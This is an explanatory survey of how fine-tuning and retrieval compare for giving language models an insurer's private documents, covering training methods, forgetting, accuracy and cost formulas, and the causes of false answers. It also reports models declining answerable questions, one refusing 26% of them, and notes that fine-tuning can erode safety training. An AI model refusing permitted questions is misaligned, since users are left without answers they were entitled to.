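This happens because the loss trains the model to predict later tokens from earlier ones, and in these files the claim number never follows the address. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simplified one-layer model, which gives every possible wife of Bob exactly the same score after training on facts of the form "Alice's husband is Bob".

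The problem also affects newer models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that accuracy in the reverse direction was near zero after ordinary training of Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 4 billion weights. Training the model to restore hidden parts of sentences raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45.0%, but accuracy was zero when the celebrity's name was never hidden. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse remained about as far apart as two unrelated facts. The improved model seems to have stored each direction as a separate association.

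Other remedies change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions. Ma and colleagues added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This simple change greatly improved a model with a billion weights, which reached 50% accuracy on reversed questions without any reversed facts in its training data.

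A model answers reversed questions far more accurately when the fact is in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the celebrity facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. It scored near zero on reversed questions after fine-tuning, but close to perfect with the same texts in the prompt. They also found that fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of related statements, perhaps because other statements led to the same answer. The insurer's manual may resemble that system more than the claim files do, because its rules are connected.

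### Synthetic restatements

Documents rarely state a fact in enough ways, so a language model can write the missing versions before training. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also put the whole dataset in its prompt and asked for conclusions that connected one document with the others. After fine-tuning on both the original data and these additions, the model answered reversed questions almost as well as it did with the facts in its prompt. The method uses the model's ability to reason better about facts in its prompt than about facts learned through fine-tuning to write more useful training text.

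Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this for 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Plain paraphrases soon stopped helping, which they attributed to a lack of variety. Their method, EntiGraph, first has a model list the people, places and ideas in a document. The model then writes a new text about how each pair and each group of three relate in that document. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the method can produce thousands of different texts from it.

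They generated 455 million tokens this way and used them to continue pre-training Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Without access to the books, the model gained 80% as much accuracy as it would have gained with them available. Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

The synthetic text was 350 times as long as the originals. At that ratio, the insurer's 160,000-token manual would become 56 million tokens, which is manageable, but the 160 million tokens of claim files would become 56 billion. Every customer's details would then occur many times in the training data, which matters for confidentiality because a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. If an outside supplier's model writes the restatements, that supplier also receives all the files.

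Later methods let the model choose the exercises. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), a model proposes study strategies for each document, including paraphrases, questions and concept maps, and then applies them. *EVE* (2026) used this technique to produce training documents for a specialist Earth observation model.

The restatements reflect the generating model's choices and mistakes. Yang, Band and colleagues kept the source document in the prompt to limit invented statements, but omissions are harder to notice. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) points out that content the generator does not select may never enter training, even if the synthetic text is fluent and useful. For the insurer, a generator could write dozens of questions about the 45-day limit and none about the customer's obligation to turn off the water or leave the heating on. To find such gaps, someone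 would have to check the synthetic text against the manual clause by clause.

### Reinforcement learning for new facts

Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, argue that better training text is not enough, because supervised fine-tuning ties facts to the questions used in training. Their alternative, GRIN, has three stages:

1. The model writes simple questions and answers from each sentence of the documents, and supervised fine-tuning trains it on them.
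2. With a whole document in its prompt, the model writes more varied questions and a reference answer to each. Some of these connect facts from different sentences.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model on these questions without the documents.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at the third stage. The model generates eight answers to a question about an unfamiliar fact, all eight are wrong and get the same score, and the update has nothing to favour. GRIN adds the reference answer to the group. Each answer i has a reward Rᵢ, which depends mainly on whether it contains the key fact, with smaller amounts for correct format and similar wording. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's average:

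Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R).

In a simplified version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If all eight generated answers are wrong, the average reward across those eight and the reference answer is 1/9. The reference answer then gets an advantage of 8/9 and each wrong answer gets −1/9, so the update pulls the model strongly towards the reference. Once all eight generated answers are right, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops, which limits how closely the model copies the reference wording.

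GRIN was tested on 776 documents whose facts were new to Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. Self-Tuning, the best supervised method in the comparison, also trains on varied material that the model generates itself.

| Training | Single facts | Several facts at once | Conclusions from facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on GRIN's questions | 28% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
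| Self-Tuning | 55% | 11% | 7% | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| GRIN | 52% | 21% | 32% | 35% |

GRIN did no better than Self-Tuning at recalling single facts. Its advantage came from questions that required combining facts, such as using two dates to work out how old someone was when appointed. Supervised training on the same questions scored 14%, which is good evidence that GRIN's method caused the improvement. In further tests, the supervised methods still scored lower after up to 50 passes over the data, so extra computation does not explain the gap either.

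A second test is closer to the insurer's monthly revisions. Hou and colleagues rewrote 252 articles to contradict what the model had already learned, then trained it on the new versions. GRIN averaged 43.7% and Self-Tuning 24.6%. Even after GRIN training, for 24% of the single-fact questions, at least one of five answers contained the old fact. An insurer that trained a model on the March limit of 30 days and then on the April limit of 45 would have to expect some answers to contain the old figure.

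The gain also depends on the model. With Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion weights, GRIN scored 30.5% on the rewritten articles and Self-Tuning 27.2%. All the tests used encyclopedia-style text and a single round of training, so it is still unknown how well the method would work with twelve revisions a year.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The loss on the insurer's documents measures only how well the model predicts those documents. If an update improves predictions about burst pipes but makes the model worse at arithmetic or at writing French, the loss does not reflect the damage. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when later training severely damages a model's earlier knowledge or skills. The two-weight example shows how this can happen, because a change made for one prompt altered the score for another.

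Xu and colleagues measured how well models retain facts from earlier rounds of training. They added news articles in batches, from 20,000 articles up to 100,000, and trained only on the new ones each time. With full fine-tuning, accuracy fell from about 27% to about 12%, and LoRA also lost accuracy. Mixing older articles into each batch, called replay, slowed the decline but still left full fine-tuning at about 18%. Their own design keeps the original weights in one part of the network, puts new knowledge in another and trains a small component to choose between them. Its accuracy stayed above 30% even without replay.

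These figures do not measure how much general ability a model loses, which depends on the data, the learning rate and the length of training. The insurer would therefore have to test the model on unrelated tasks before and after each run. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, because it can change the weights that a model's refusals depend on.

Developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's output probabilities. Hou and colleagues set this penalty at 5, compared with a typical 0.01 to 0.1, because learning new facts shifted the weights so much early in training. LoRA instead leaves the original matrix W intact, so removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is loaded, BA affects every prompt, including those unrelated to insurance.

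### Fine-tuning as a service

An organisation can fine-tune a model without its own training hardware by using a fine-tuning service. It uploads a file of training examples, and the supplier trains the model and hosts it. The organisation then sends questions to the fine-tuned model much as it would to the original. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 this way, through OpenAI's API.

LoRA reduces the storage needed for such hosting. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 full copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with 100 adapters needs about 354 gigabytes. The supplier can load a customer's adapter when that customer sends a question. But an adapter is a correction to a specific W, so if the supplier withdraws the underlying model, the customer has to train a new adapter for its replacement.

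The claim files go to the supplier once, as a training file, and later questions need not include passages from them. But the supplier holds the training file for as long as its terms allow, along with the weights trained on it. Any synthetic restatements of the files are another copy.

Each revision of the manual requires a new training run. The insurer could start from the original model and train on the complete current manual, which avoids leftovers from earlier versions but means repeating all the training. Or it could continue from last month's model and train only on the changes. This takes less computation, but the model may give old limits or forget older clauses, the two problems measured above. In either case, the insurer has to test the new model before staff use it.

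## Accuracy on private data: tests of the two methods side by side

Since 2023, researchers have compared the two methods by asking a fine-tuned model and a retrieval system the same questions. Retrieval scored higher in nearly all the early tests. Fine-tuned models have scored higher in some of the later ones, partly because they were trained on far more text and partly because some of the tests measured skill gained through practice as well as knowledge.

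### What a fair comparison needs

The data must be new to the model, because fine-tuning on text from its original training may only make stored facts easier to recall. Researchers use news from after the model's training, or company documents that were never public. They also need a score for the model without fine-tuning or retrieval, because test questions can be partly guessable. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about events after its training. It chose the right option 48.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

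Both systems must answer the same questions, and the fine-tuned model must not have trained on them.

Separating knowledge from format is harder. If the insurer's test asks only for a clause number, a general model that writes a correct paragraph may lose marks. After fine-tuning on a thousand example answers, it writes a clause number every time, and its score rises even if it has learned nothing about the manual. To measure the two effects separately, the insurer could train one model on practice questions about unrelated documents and another on the same questions plus the manual. Any difference between their scores then comes from the manual. The retrieval system needs the same practice, or it starts at a disadvantage, but few published comparisons give it that practice.

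### How retrieval accuracy breaks down

Let r be the probability that the search puts the right passage in the prompt. Let a be the model's accuracy when the passage is there, and b its accuracy when the passage is missing. Then

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b.

With r = 0.9, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, accuracy is 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. If the search gets worse and r falls to 0.8, accuracy drops to 0.76.

A fine-tuned model without retrieval has a single accuracy, f. Retrieval does better as long as

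r > (f − b) / (a − b).

If f = 0.6 and the other values stay the same, retrieval is more accurate than fine-tuning when it finds the right passage for more than 57% of the questions. That rate is easy to reach with a well-organised manual but not with every collection. Prior and colleagues' best method found only 47% of the relevant sections of the German Civil Code. If r were 0.47, retrieval would have an accuracy of 0.53, below the fine-tuned model's 0.6.

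Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, measured all three quantities on 436 questions about combustion science, after discarding any that GPT-5 could answer without help. Their system searched 2,982 passages and put the best five in the prompt. It found the source passage for 43.7% of the questions. Accuracy was about 70% with that passage and about 50% without it, so the formula gives 0.437 × 0.70 + 0.563 × 0.50 = 58.7%. The measured accuracy was 58.2%.

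When the models received only the source passage, they reached 87.3%. This is 17 points above 70%, which suggests that the other four passages distracted them. The value of b also depends on the collection. When the search missed the source, the models still reached 50%, probably because other passages on the same subject contained part of the answer. Without any passages, they scored 23%. When Yang, Mao and colleagues filled the store with passages that held no answers, accuracy fell to 21%, slightly worse than with no retrieval.

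The formula also shows why combining the methods can help or hurt. Fine-tuning on the records should raise b, since the model learns some of their content and can use it when the search fails. If b rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first example, accuracy goes from 0.83 to 0.87. But fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using its prompt. If a falls from 0.9 to 0.8 at the same time, accuracy is 0.78, below the 0.83 for retrieval alone.

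### Results from 2023 and 2024

Ovadia and colleagues wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023. They gave three open models the relevant Wikipedia text, either through retrieval or through continued pre-training. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 87.5% with retrieval, to 50.4% after training on the original text, and to 58.8% after training on ten paraphrases of each passage. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 21.9% after training on the original text.

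Adding retrieval to the paraphrase-trained Mistral gave 83.0%, less than retrieval alone. The same happened with the other two models, which fits the case in which a falls. The fine-tuned models had no practice questions, so format did not help them. They also had very little to learn from, since ten paraphrases are few compared with the amounts of synthetic text in later, more successful experiments.

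Two other studies also favoured retrieval, alone or combined with fine-tuning. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) compared the methods on Wikipedia subjects of varying popularity. Retrieval was much more accurate, especially on obscure subjects. Most of an insurer's records resemble the obscure subjects, since no public text mentions them. *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, 2024) used agricultural data and got the best results from combining the two methods. This conflicts with Ovadia and colleagues' result on whether combining them is worthwhile, and later studies conflict on this too.

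### BMW's test on company documents

The comparison closest to the insurer's situation comes from the carmaker BMW. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, used two of the company's own document collections:

- **Car manuals.** 2,168 sections, averaging 107 tokens, in everyday language. Customers can read them, so the models may have seen parts before.
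- **Quality tickets.** 3,456 internal reports of vehicle defects, averaging 393 tokens, full of part numbers, error codes and abbreviations.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote questions and answers from each section and ticket. The researchers set aside 1,417 manual questions and 2,294 ticket questions for testing, and used the remaining 13,936 manual questions and 10,704 ticket questions for supervised fine-tuning. They tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and two open Llama models with 70 billion and 3 billion weights. They ran each model unchanged, with fine-tuning, with retrieval and with both. GPT-4o also judged whether the answers were correct.

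Retrieval was consistently more accurate than fine-tuning. It also reduced the advantage of expensive models. Without retrieval or fine-tuning, GPT-4o was much more accurate about the cars than the Llama models, but with retrieval the 70-billion-weight Llama matched it. *Agri-Query* (2025) found something similar with an agricultural machine's manual. Its system, which combined keyword and embedding search, reached 88.0% accuracy with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86.1% with Qwen 2.5, an open model with only 7 billion weights.

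Adding fine-tuning to retrieval made no statistically detectable difference on the manuals for either Llama model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama with both methods also did not differ detectably from GPT-4o with retrieval.

Retrieval did better in this test, even though the format should have favoured fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned models had been trained on questions of the same kind. They clearly learned the format. On the manuals, the unchanged GPT-4o wrote 166 tokens per answer and the fine-tuned version wrote 26, close to the 15 of the reference answers.

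However, Sturm and colleagues used little material for fine-tuning. Their practice questions and answers were about twice as long in total as the manuals, but only about a third as long as the tickets. They trained the GPT models on this material once and the Llama models twice. The test is therefore good evidence against the cheap, ordinary fine-tuning run that many companies would buy, but it provides little evidence about what a larger run could do.

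### The cost of a correct answer

A system with a low price per question can be expensive if its answers are often wrong. Sturm and colleagues therefore calculated the expected cost of getting one correct answer, including the user's time. The calculation extends an earlier measure called cost-of-pass. Let

- G be the cost of generating an answer,
- V the cost of having a person check it,
- H the cost of doing the task by hand,
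- S the probability that the answer is correct, and
- t the probability that the user tries again after a wrong answer.

The user always pays G + V. If the answer is wrong, the user either asks again, and faces the same expected cost C, or gives up and does the work by hand:

C = G + V + (1 − S) × [t·C + (1 − t)·H].

Solving for C gives

C = [G + V + H(1 − t)(1 − S)] / [1 − t(1 − S)].

The researchers set H at $1 and V at $0.10. On the quality tickets, the unchanged model cost as much as $1.43 per correct answer, so the company would have saved money by leaving the work to people. Fine-tuned models cost about as much on the tickets. Retrieval cost the most to run, but its total cost was the lowest because people had fewer wrong answers to deal with.

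Rearranging the formula shows when a system loses money:

C = H + (G + V − H·S) / [1 − t(1 − S)].

The system costs more than manual work whenever S is below (G + V)/H. With these prices and a generation cost of about a cent, that threshold is 11%, so a system that costs $1.43 must be wrong about nine times in ten or more. The loss grows when users retry after a failure. At 5% accuracy, the cost is $1.11 if they retry half the time and $1.41 if they retry 90% of the time.

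Generating answers costs little compared with paying people. At the study's prices, a GPT-4o answer about a ticket costs about 0.15 cents without retrieval and 1.2 cents with it, because ten retrieved tickets add nearly 4,000 tokens to the prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the ticket questions costs about $14, but hosting the fine-tuned model costs $1.70 an hour, whether or not anyone uses it. At ten questions an hour, hosting adds 17 cents to each. If the model is retrained weekly, as the study assumes, it becomes cheaper to run than retrieval only above roughly 160 questions an hour.

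The formula assumes that checking always catches a wrong answer, but a claims handler who accepts a wrong limit costs the insurer far more than ten cents. The formula also uses the same V for both methods, although a handler can check an answer more quickly when retrieval puts the relevant clause on the screen. Both simplifications probably make fine-tuning look better than it would be in the insurer's office.

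### A test that supervised fine-tuning won

The Wikipedia experiment whose retrieval pipeline served as an example earlier had the opposite result. Yang, Song and colleagues used more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, each of which required combining several facts. All three of their models predated the events. The results for Mistral 7B were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
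| Unchanged model | 27.6% |
| Continued pre-training | 32.0% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% |

The unchanged model did little better than guessing, so the facts were new to it. Continued pre-training added only about four points. Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 16 points, and the order was the same for the other two models.

The 81.3% reflects more than knowledge, because the fine-tuned model was also trained specifically for this kind of test. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers added a classification head, a small trained component that picks one of the four options instead of generating text. The retrieval system used the ordinary model, with only three worked examples in its prompt and no training for the test.

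The practice questions also came from the same texts as the test questions. The researchers cut the articles into 200-token passages, and for each passage DeepSeek-R1 wrote two practice questions and GPT-4 wrote two test questions. The wording differed, but a practice question could easily reveal the answer to a test question. A model that learns facts this way has still learned them, and an insurer could train a model on its manual in the same way. But the training could also have taught the model to recognise wrong options by their style, since language models wrote those too.

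Results on QASC, an older public science test, suggest that practice matters a great deal. Its questions have eight options each and cover school science that was probably in the models' original training data. Supervised fine-tuning still raised Mistral's score on the physics questions from 35.4% to 80.6%, while retrieval reached 63.4%. These scores are very close to those for the 2024 events, although there was much less new material to learn.

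It is unclear how much of the gain on the events came from knowledge rather than practice. Training the same classification head on questions about different events would show how much came from practice, and adding the head to the retrieval system would make the comparison fair. BMW's fine-tuned models were also trained on questions from the same documents as the test, but they had to write out their answers, and retrieval did better. The answer format probably explains part of the difference between the two results, though the models and the amount of training also differed.

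### Matching retrieval with much more training text

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from an experiment that used far more synthetic text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used QuaLITY, the same collection as the EntiGraph experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of model-written text, which consisted of questions with explained answers, rewritten documents, or both. Accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval when the text was all of one kind, but kept rising and overtook retrieval when the two kinds were mixed in equal parts. Telling the writing model to focus each rewritten document on a particular question improved the results further.

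The researchers then tried the same method on medical documents and company accounts, and with the model Qwen3 8B. They compared it with a good retrieval system, which fetched 128 chunks and used a reranker to choose the best eight.

| Test | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuaLITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical documents | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
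| Medical documents | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Company accounts | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Company accounts | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, mostly by a few points. The test on company accounts had only 150 questions, so its differences are uncertain. Combining the two methods beat using either alone in every case, and scored an average of 5.9 points higher than retrieval. On the medical documents, retrieval and training scored about the same, and combining them added nine or ten points with Llama, so the two methods must often have failed on different questions.

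Han and colleagues also ran something close to the control for format. They trained one model on rewritten QuaLITY documents and practice questions about the unrelated medical documents. It did better than a model trained only on the rewritten documents, so practice in recalling and explaining facts helped even when the questions concerned another subject. Practice questions about QuaLITY helped more, which shows that they also taught facts. The retrieval system in the table used a model without either kind of practice, so some of the lead over retrieval, and some of the gain from the combination, may come from practice.

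Smaller models need more training text. The researchers estimated that Qwen3 models would match retrieval on QuaLITY after training on 102 times the original number of tokens for the version with 14 billion weights, 142 times for 8 billion and 813 times for 1.7 billion. For the 8-billion version, the insurer's 160,000-token manual would become 23 million tokens, and its claim files 23 billion. The largest run, with 700 million tokens, would take 18.5 hours on a single H100 graphics chip at its full theoretical speed, and real chips run well below that. Training on the manual is practical, even every month. Training on the claim files would take at least 600 hours, and the insurer would open new claims every day during that time.

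### Training a model to use retrieved passages

An organisation can also fine-tune a model to read retrieved passages better and leave the facts in the store. The best-known version is RAFT, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, which Zhang, Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024. Each training example contains a question, several retrieved passages and a worked answer that quotes the relevant one. Most of the passages are irrelevant, and in some examples all of them are. The model learns to pick out the useful passage and ignore the rest. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025), which cites RAFT, argues for this kind of training in dialogue systems.

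RAFT tries to raise a in the formula. The combustion test left room for this, since accuracy was 70% when the right passage was among five and 87% when it was alone. But RAFT can do little to raise r, which was the bigger problem in that test. If the search had found every source passage, accuracy would have risen from about 59% to 70%. If the search had stayed the same but the model had ignored every distracting passage, accuracy would have risen to about 66%.

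In the earlier experiments, by contrast, BMW's models and those of Ovadia and colleagues trained without retrieved passages and received them only during the test. A model that has learned to answer from memory may make less use of its prompt, which could explain why adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model sometimes gives a worse result than retrieval alone. For the insurer, RAFT has a practical advantage over training on the manual. It trains the model to read clauses, a skill that stays useful when a clause changes, so a monthly revision does not require a new training run.

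### Replacing the search with trained memory

Xu and colleagues also compared retrieval with RING, their three-stage method for recalling a passage from the model's weights. The news articles were all published after the model's original training. All of them were in the continued pre-training data, but the articles behind the test questions were left out of the two later stages. To score well, the model therefore needed knowledge from the articles as well as practice with the format.

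With Qwen3-8B, the best retrieval pipeline answered 39.5% of the English questions correctly, compared with 35.1% for RING, and it led by almost nine points in Chinese. With Qwen3-14B, RING scored higher in English (41.2% to 38.3%) but lower in Chinese (37.9% to 39.8%). So RING beat the best retrieval pipeline in one of four comparisons. Oddly, retrieval did slightly worse with the larger model, but RING's 41.2% also exceeds the 39.5% that retrieval scored with the smaller one.

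RING had a clearer advantage in speed. It began its answer after 0.4 seconds with the smaller model, compared with 4.05 seconds for the best retrieval pipeline, because it has no index to search and no long passages to process. But it needs more training whenever the records change, and Xu and colleagues warn that the passage it generates from memory may differ from the original.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, kept the main model unchanged and trained a small expert model (1.7 billion weights) for each field, using the field's documents and example questions. A router chooses which expert, if any, a question needs, and it chose correctly for 99.6% of the questions. The chosen expert drafts background text, and other trained components compress the expert's internal activations into four embeddings, which go into the main model's prompt in place of retrieved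 passages.

They tested this on catalytic materials and on adjuvants, substances that strengthen the response to a vaccine. GPT-4o scored the answers.

| Method | Materials | Adjuvants | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Qwen3-8B | 6.08 | 5.61 | 42.2% |
| Retrieval | 6.75 | 6.04 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 7.92 | 6.72 | 37.7% |
| Generation-Augmented Generation | 8.40 | 7.19 | 42.4% |

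Both trained methods beat retrieval in both fields. LoRA reduced the model's accuracy on general questions by more than four points, whereas the expert method left it intact. The expert method also added only four tokens to the prompt, compared with 666 for retrieval, but it was only slightly faster, taking 10.6 seconds per answer instead of 11.8.

The scores again reflect the form of the answers as well as the knowledge in them, because the other methods had been trained on example questions from the same scientific benchmarks and the retrieval system had not. The judge rated the materials answers separately for accuracy and usability. LoRA led retrieval by 0.95 points on accuracy and 2.07 on usability, so much of its advantage was in how useful the answers looked. The expert method led retrieval by 1.55 and 1.91, which is better evidence that it supplied more correct content. The result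 comes from the expert method's own developers and covers two narrow scientific fields whose specialised vocabulary ordinary search handles badly.

### Tasks that suit fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has its clearest advantage on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting incoming letters into complaints, new claims and address changes. The 81.3% on the 2024 events is good evidence for that use, because the classification head learned to pick one of several labels. A stable collection also favours training, particularly when users need answers within a second. Questions about the overall meaning of a long document may favour it too, because no small group of passages contains the answer. That could be one reason training overtook retrieval on QuaLITY's long texts, though Han and colleagues did not test this.

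Retrieval has generally been more accurate than fine-tuning on obscure facts, on records that change often, and where an organisation can afford only a modest training run. All three conditions apply to the insurer's claim files. The choice is less clear for its manual, which is small enough for intensive training and changes only once a month.

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 date from 2023, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models from 2024, and Qwen3 from 2025. All are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models probably make better use of the passages in their prompts, which raises a and favours retrieval. But the Qwen3 estimates show that larger models need less synthetic text to learn the same facts, which favours training. An insurer choosing a current model would have to repeat the comparison on its own questions. It should measure r first,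 because that requires no training.

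## False answers and their causes under each method

Reducing wrong answers requires knowing what caused them, which an accuracy score doesn't show. In a retrieval system, an answer may be wrong because the search missed a passage, the document was out of date, or the model misread the text. A fine-tuned model makes other kinds of errors, which are harder to trace.

### True, supported and correctly cited answers

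An answer is true if it agrees with the facts. It is supported if it follows from the text in the prompt. Its citation is correct if the cited source exists and contains what the answer attributes to it. An answer can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two. Suppose a handler asks on 10 April how long a home may stand empty before cover for burst pipes ends. Clause 7 of the manual set the limit at 30 days in March, but the limit is now 45 days.

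| What happens | Answer | True | Supported | Citation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds only a paragraph on frozen pipes, and the model guesses | 45 days, citing that paragraph | Yes | No | No |
| The search finds a forgotten March copy | 30 days, citing clause 7 of the April manual | No | Yes | No |
| The search finds only the paragraph on frozen pipes, and the model recalls the March manual from fine-tuning | 30 days, citing clause 7 of the March manual | No | No | Yes |

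If the answer in the second row had cited the March manual, it would have been supported and correctly cited, but still false. Software that compares answers with prompts would have passed it.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study of legal research tools, counts an answer as a hallucination if it is false or cites a source that does not support it. Suppliers have used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis could keep its advertised promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" as long as every link led to a real document. The researchers point out that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

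A source may be real and contain the claim but still be the wrong one to rely on. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim also depends on the date, the jurisdiction and the status of the source. Insurance has the same problem. If a pipe burst on 20 March and the customer reported it in April, the March limit may well apply, in which case an answer based on the current manual would be wrong.

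### The argument that the right document prevents invention

A common argument for retrieval is that a model with the right document in its prompt has no need to make anything up. It depends on five premises:

1. The search finds the relevant passage.
2. The retrieved passages contain everything needed to settle the question.
3. The passages are up to date and do not contradict one another.
4. The model answers from the passages, even if its training suggests a different answer.
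5. The model reads the passages correctly.

If each premise held for 95% of questions, independently of the others, all five would hold for about 77% (0.95⁵). Not all of the other 23% would produce false answers, because a model can answer "I don't know". How often models do so therefore matters as much as how often the premises fail.

### Missing passages

The search often fails. In the combustion test by Yang, Mao and colleagues, it missed the source passage for more than half of the questions. Magesh and colleagues compared each legal tool's answers with the documents it displayed, and judged that poor retrieval had contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. When they asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source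 about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when the right source is missing. Each of the 5,314 questions quotes an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of several holdings (legal conclusions) the court attributed to that case. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

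Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, did worst. All six were small or cheap, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at their lowest setting, so stronger models might do better.

Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the 1,670 questions. But it chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did have a right holding, compared with less than 8% for every text-generating model.

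Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Suppose a wrong answer costs k times as much as passing the question to a person, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Answering has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and passing the question on costs 1. The system should therefore answer only if

p > 1 − 1/k.

If a wrong decision on a claim costs ten times as much as a manual check, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be correct. If both cost the same, it should always answer. Ordinary accuracy scores also favor always answering, because they treat "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer. Demir cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models keep guessing because their training and tests reward it.

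### Incomplete passages

Sometimes the search finds passages on the right subject that do not settle the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if somebody could work out a plausible, definite answer from them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage that mentions Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the set sufficient.

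The definition does not require the passages to be true, so an outdated manual can be sufficient. It also does not cover omissions that the passages give no sign of. If the software puts the burst-pipe rule and its condition in separate chunks, as in the earlier example, the chunk with the rule still looks sufficient because nothing in it shows that a condition exists.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify passages as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then applied it to three public question sets and compared how several models responded with and without sufficient passages.

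Retrieval made the models more accurate overall but less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this fall is desirable, because the retrieved passages answered many of the questions. But when the passages were insufficient, models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined.

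The larger models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. Many of these answers probably came from training, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The rate would probably be lower for an insurer's claim files, because the model's original training contained nothing about them.

Joren and colleagues tried two remedies. The first used a small statistical model to combine the sufficiency judgement with the language model's estimate that its answer was correct, and withheld answers that scored too low. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10 percentage points. The second remedy was to fine-tune models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

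Later models have the same weakness. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5, and many of them filled gaps in the evidence with plausible but unsupported statements.

### Outdated and conflicting passages

If the store contains both the March and April manuals, the search may return both versions of clause 7. *LIT-RAGBench* included tasks with contradictory passages. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction every time and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one passage without checking it against the rest. But Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 26% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

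Declining to answer is a poor solution for the insurer, because a right answer exists. If every chunk is labelled with the dates its version was in force, software can use the date of the damage to remove chunks from the wrong version before the search. This filter does not help if a chunk has no date or if a current document repeats an old rule.

Legal sources often repeat old rules. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI about the test that courts apply to abortion laws. The answer cited a real case that no court had overturned, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. Sources that did not apply to the question, because of their date, court or subject, contributed to between 23% and 38% of the hallucinations from the three tools.

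### Conflicts between the passages and the weights

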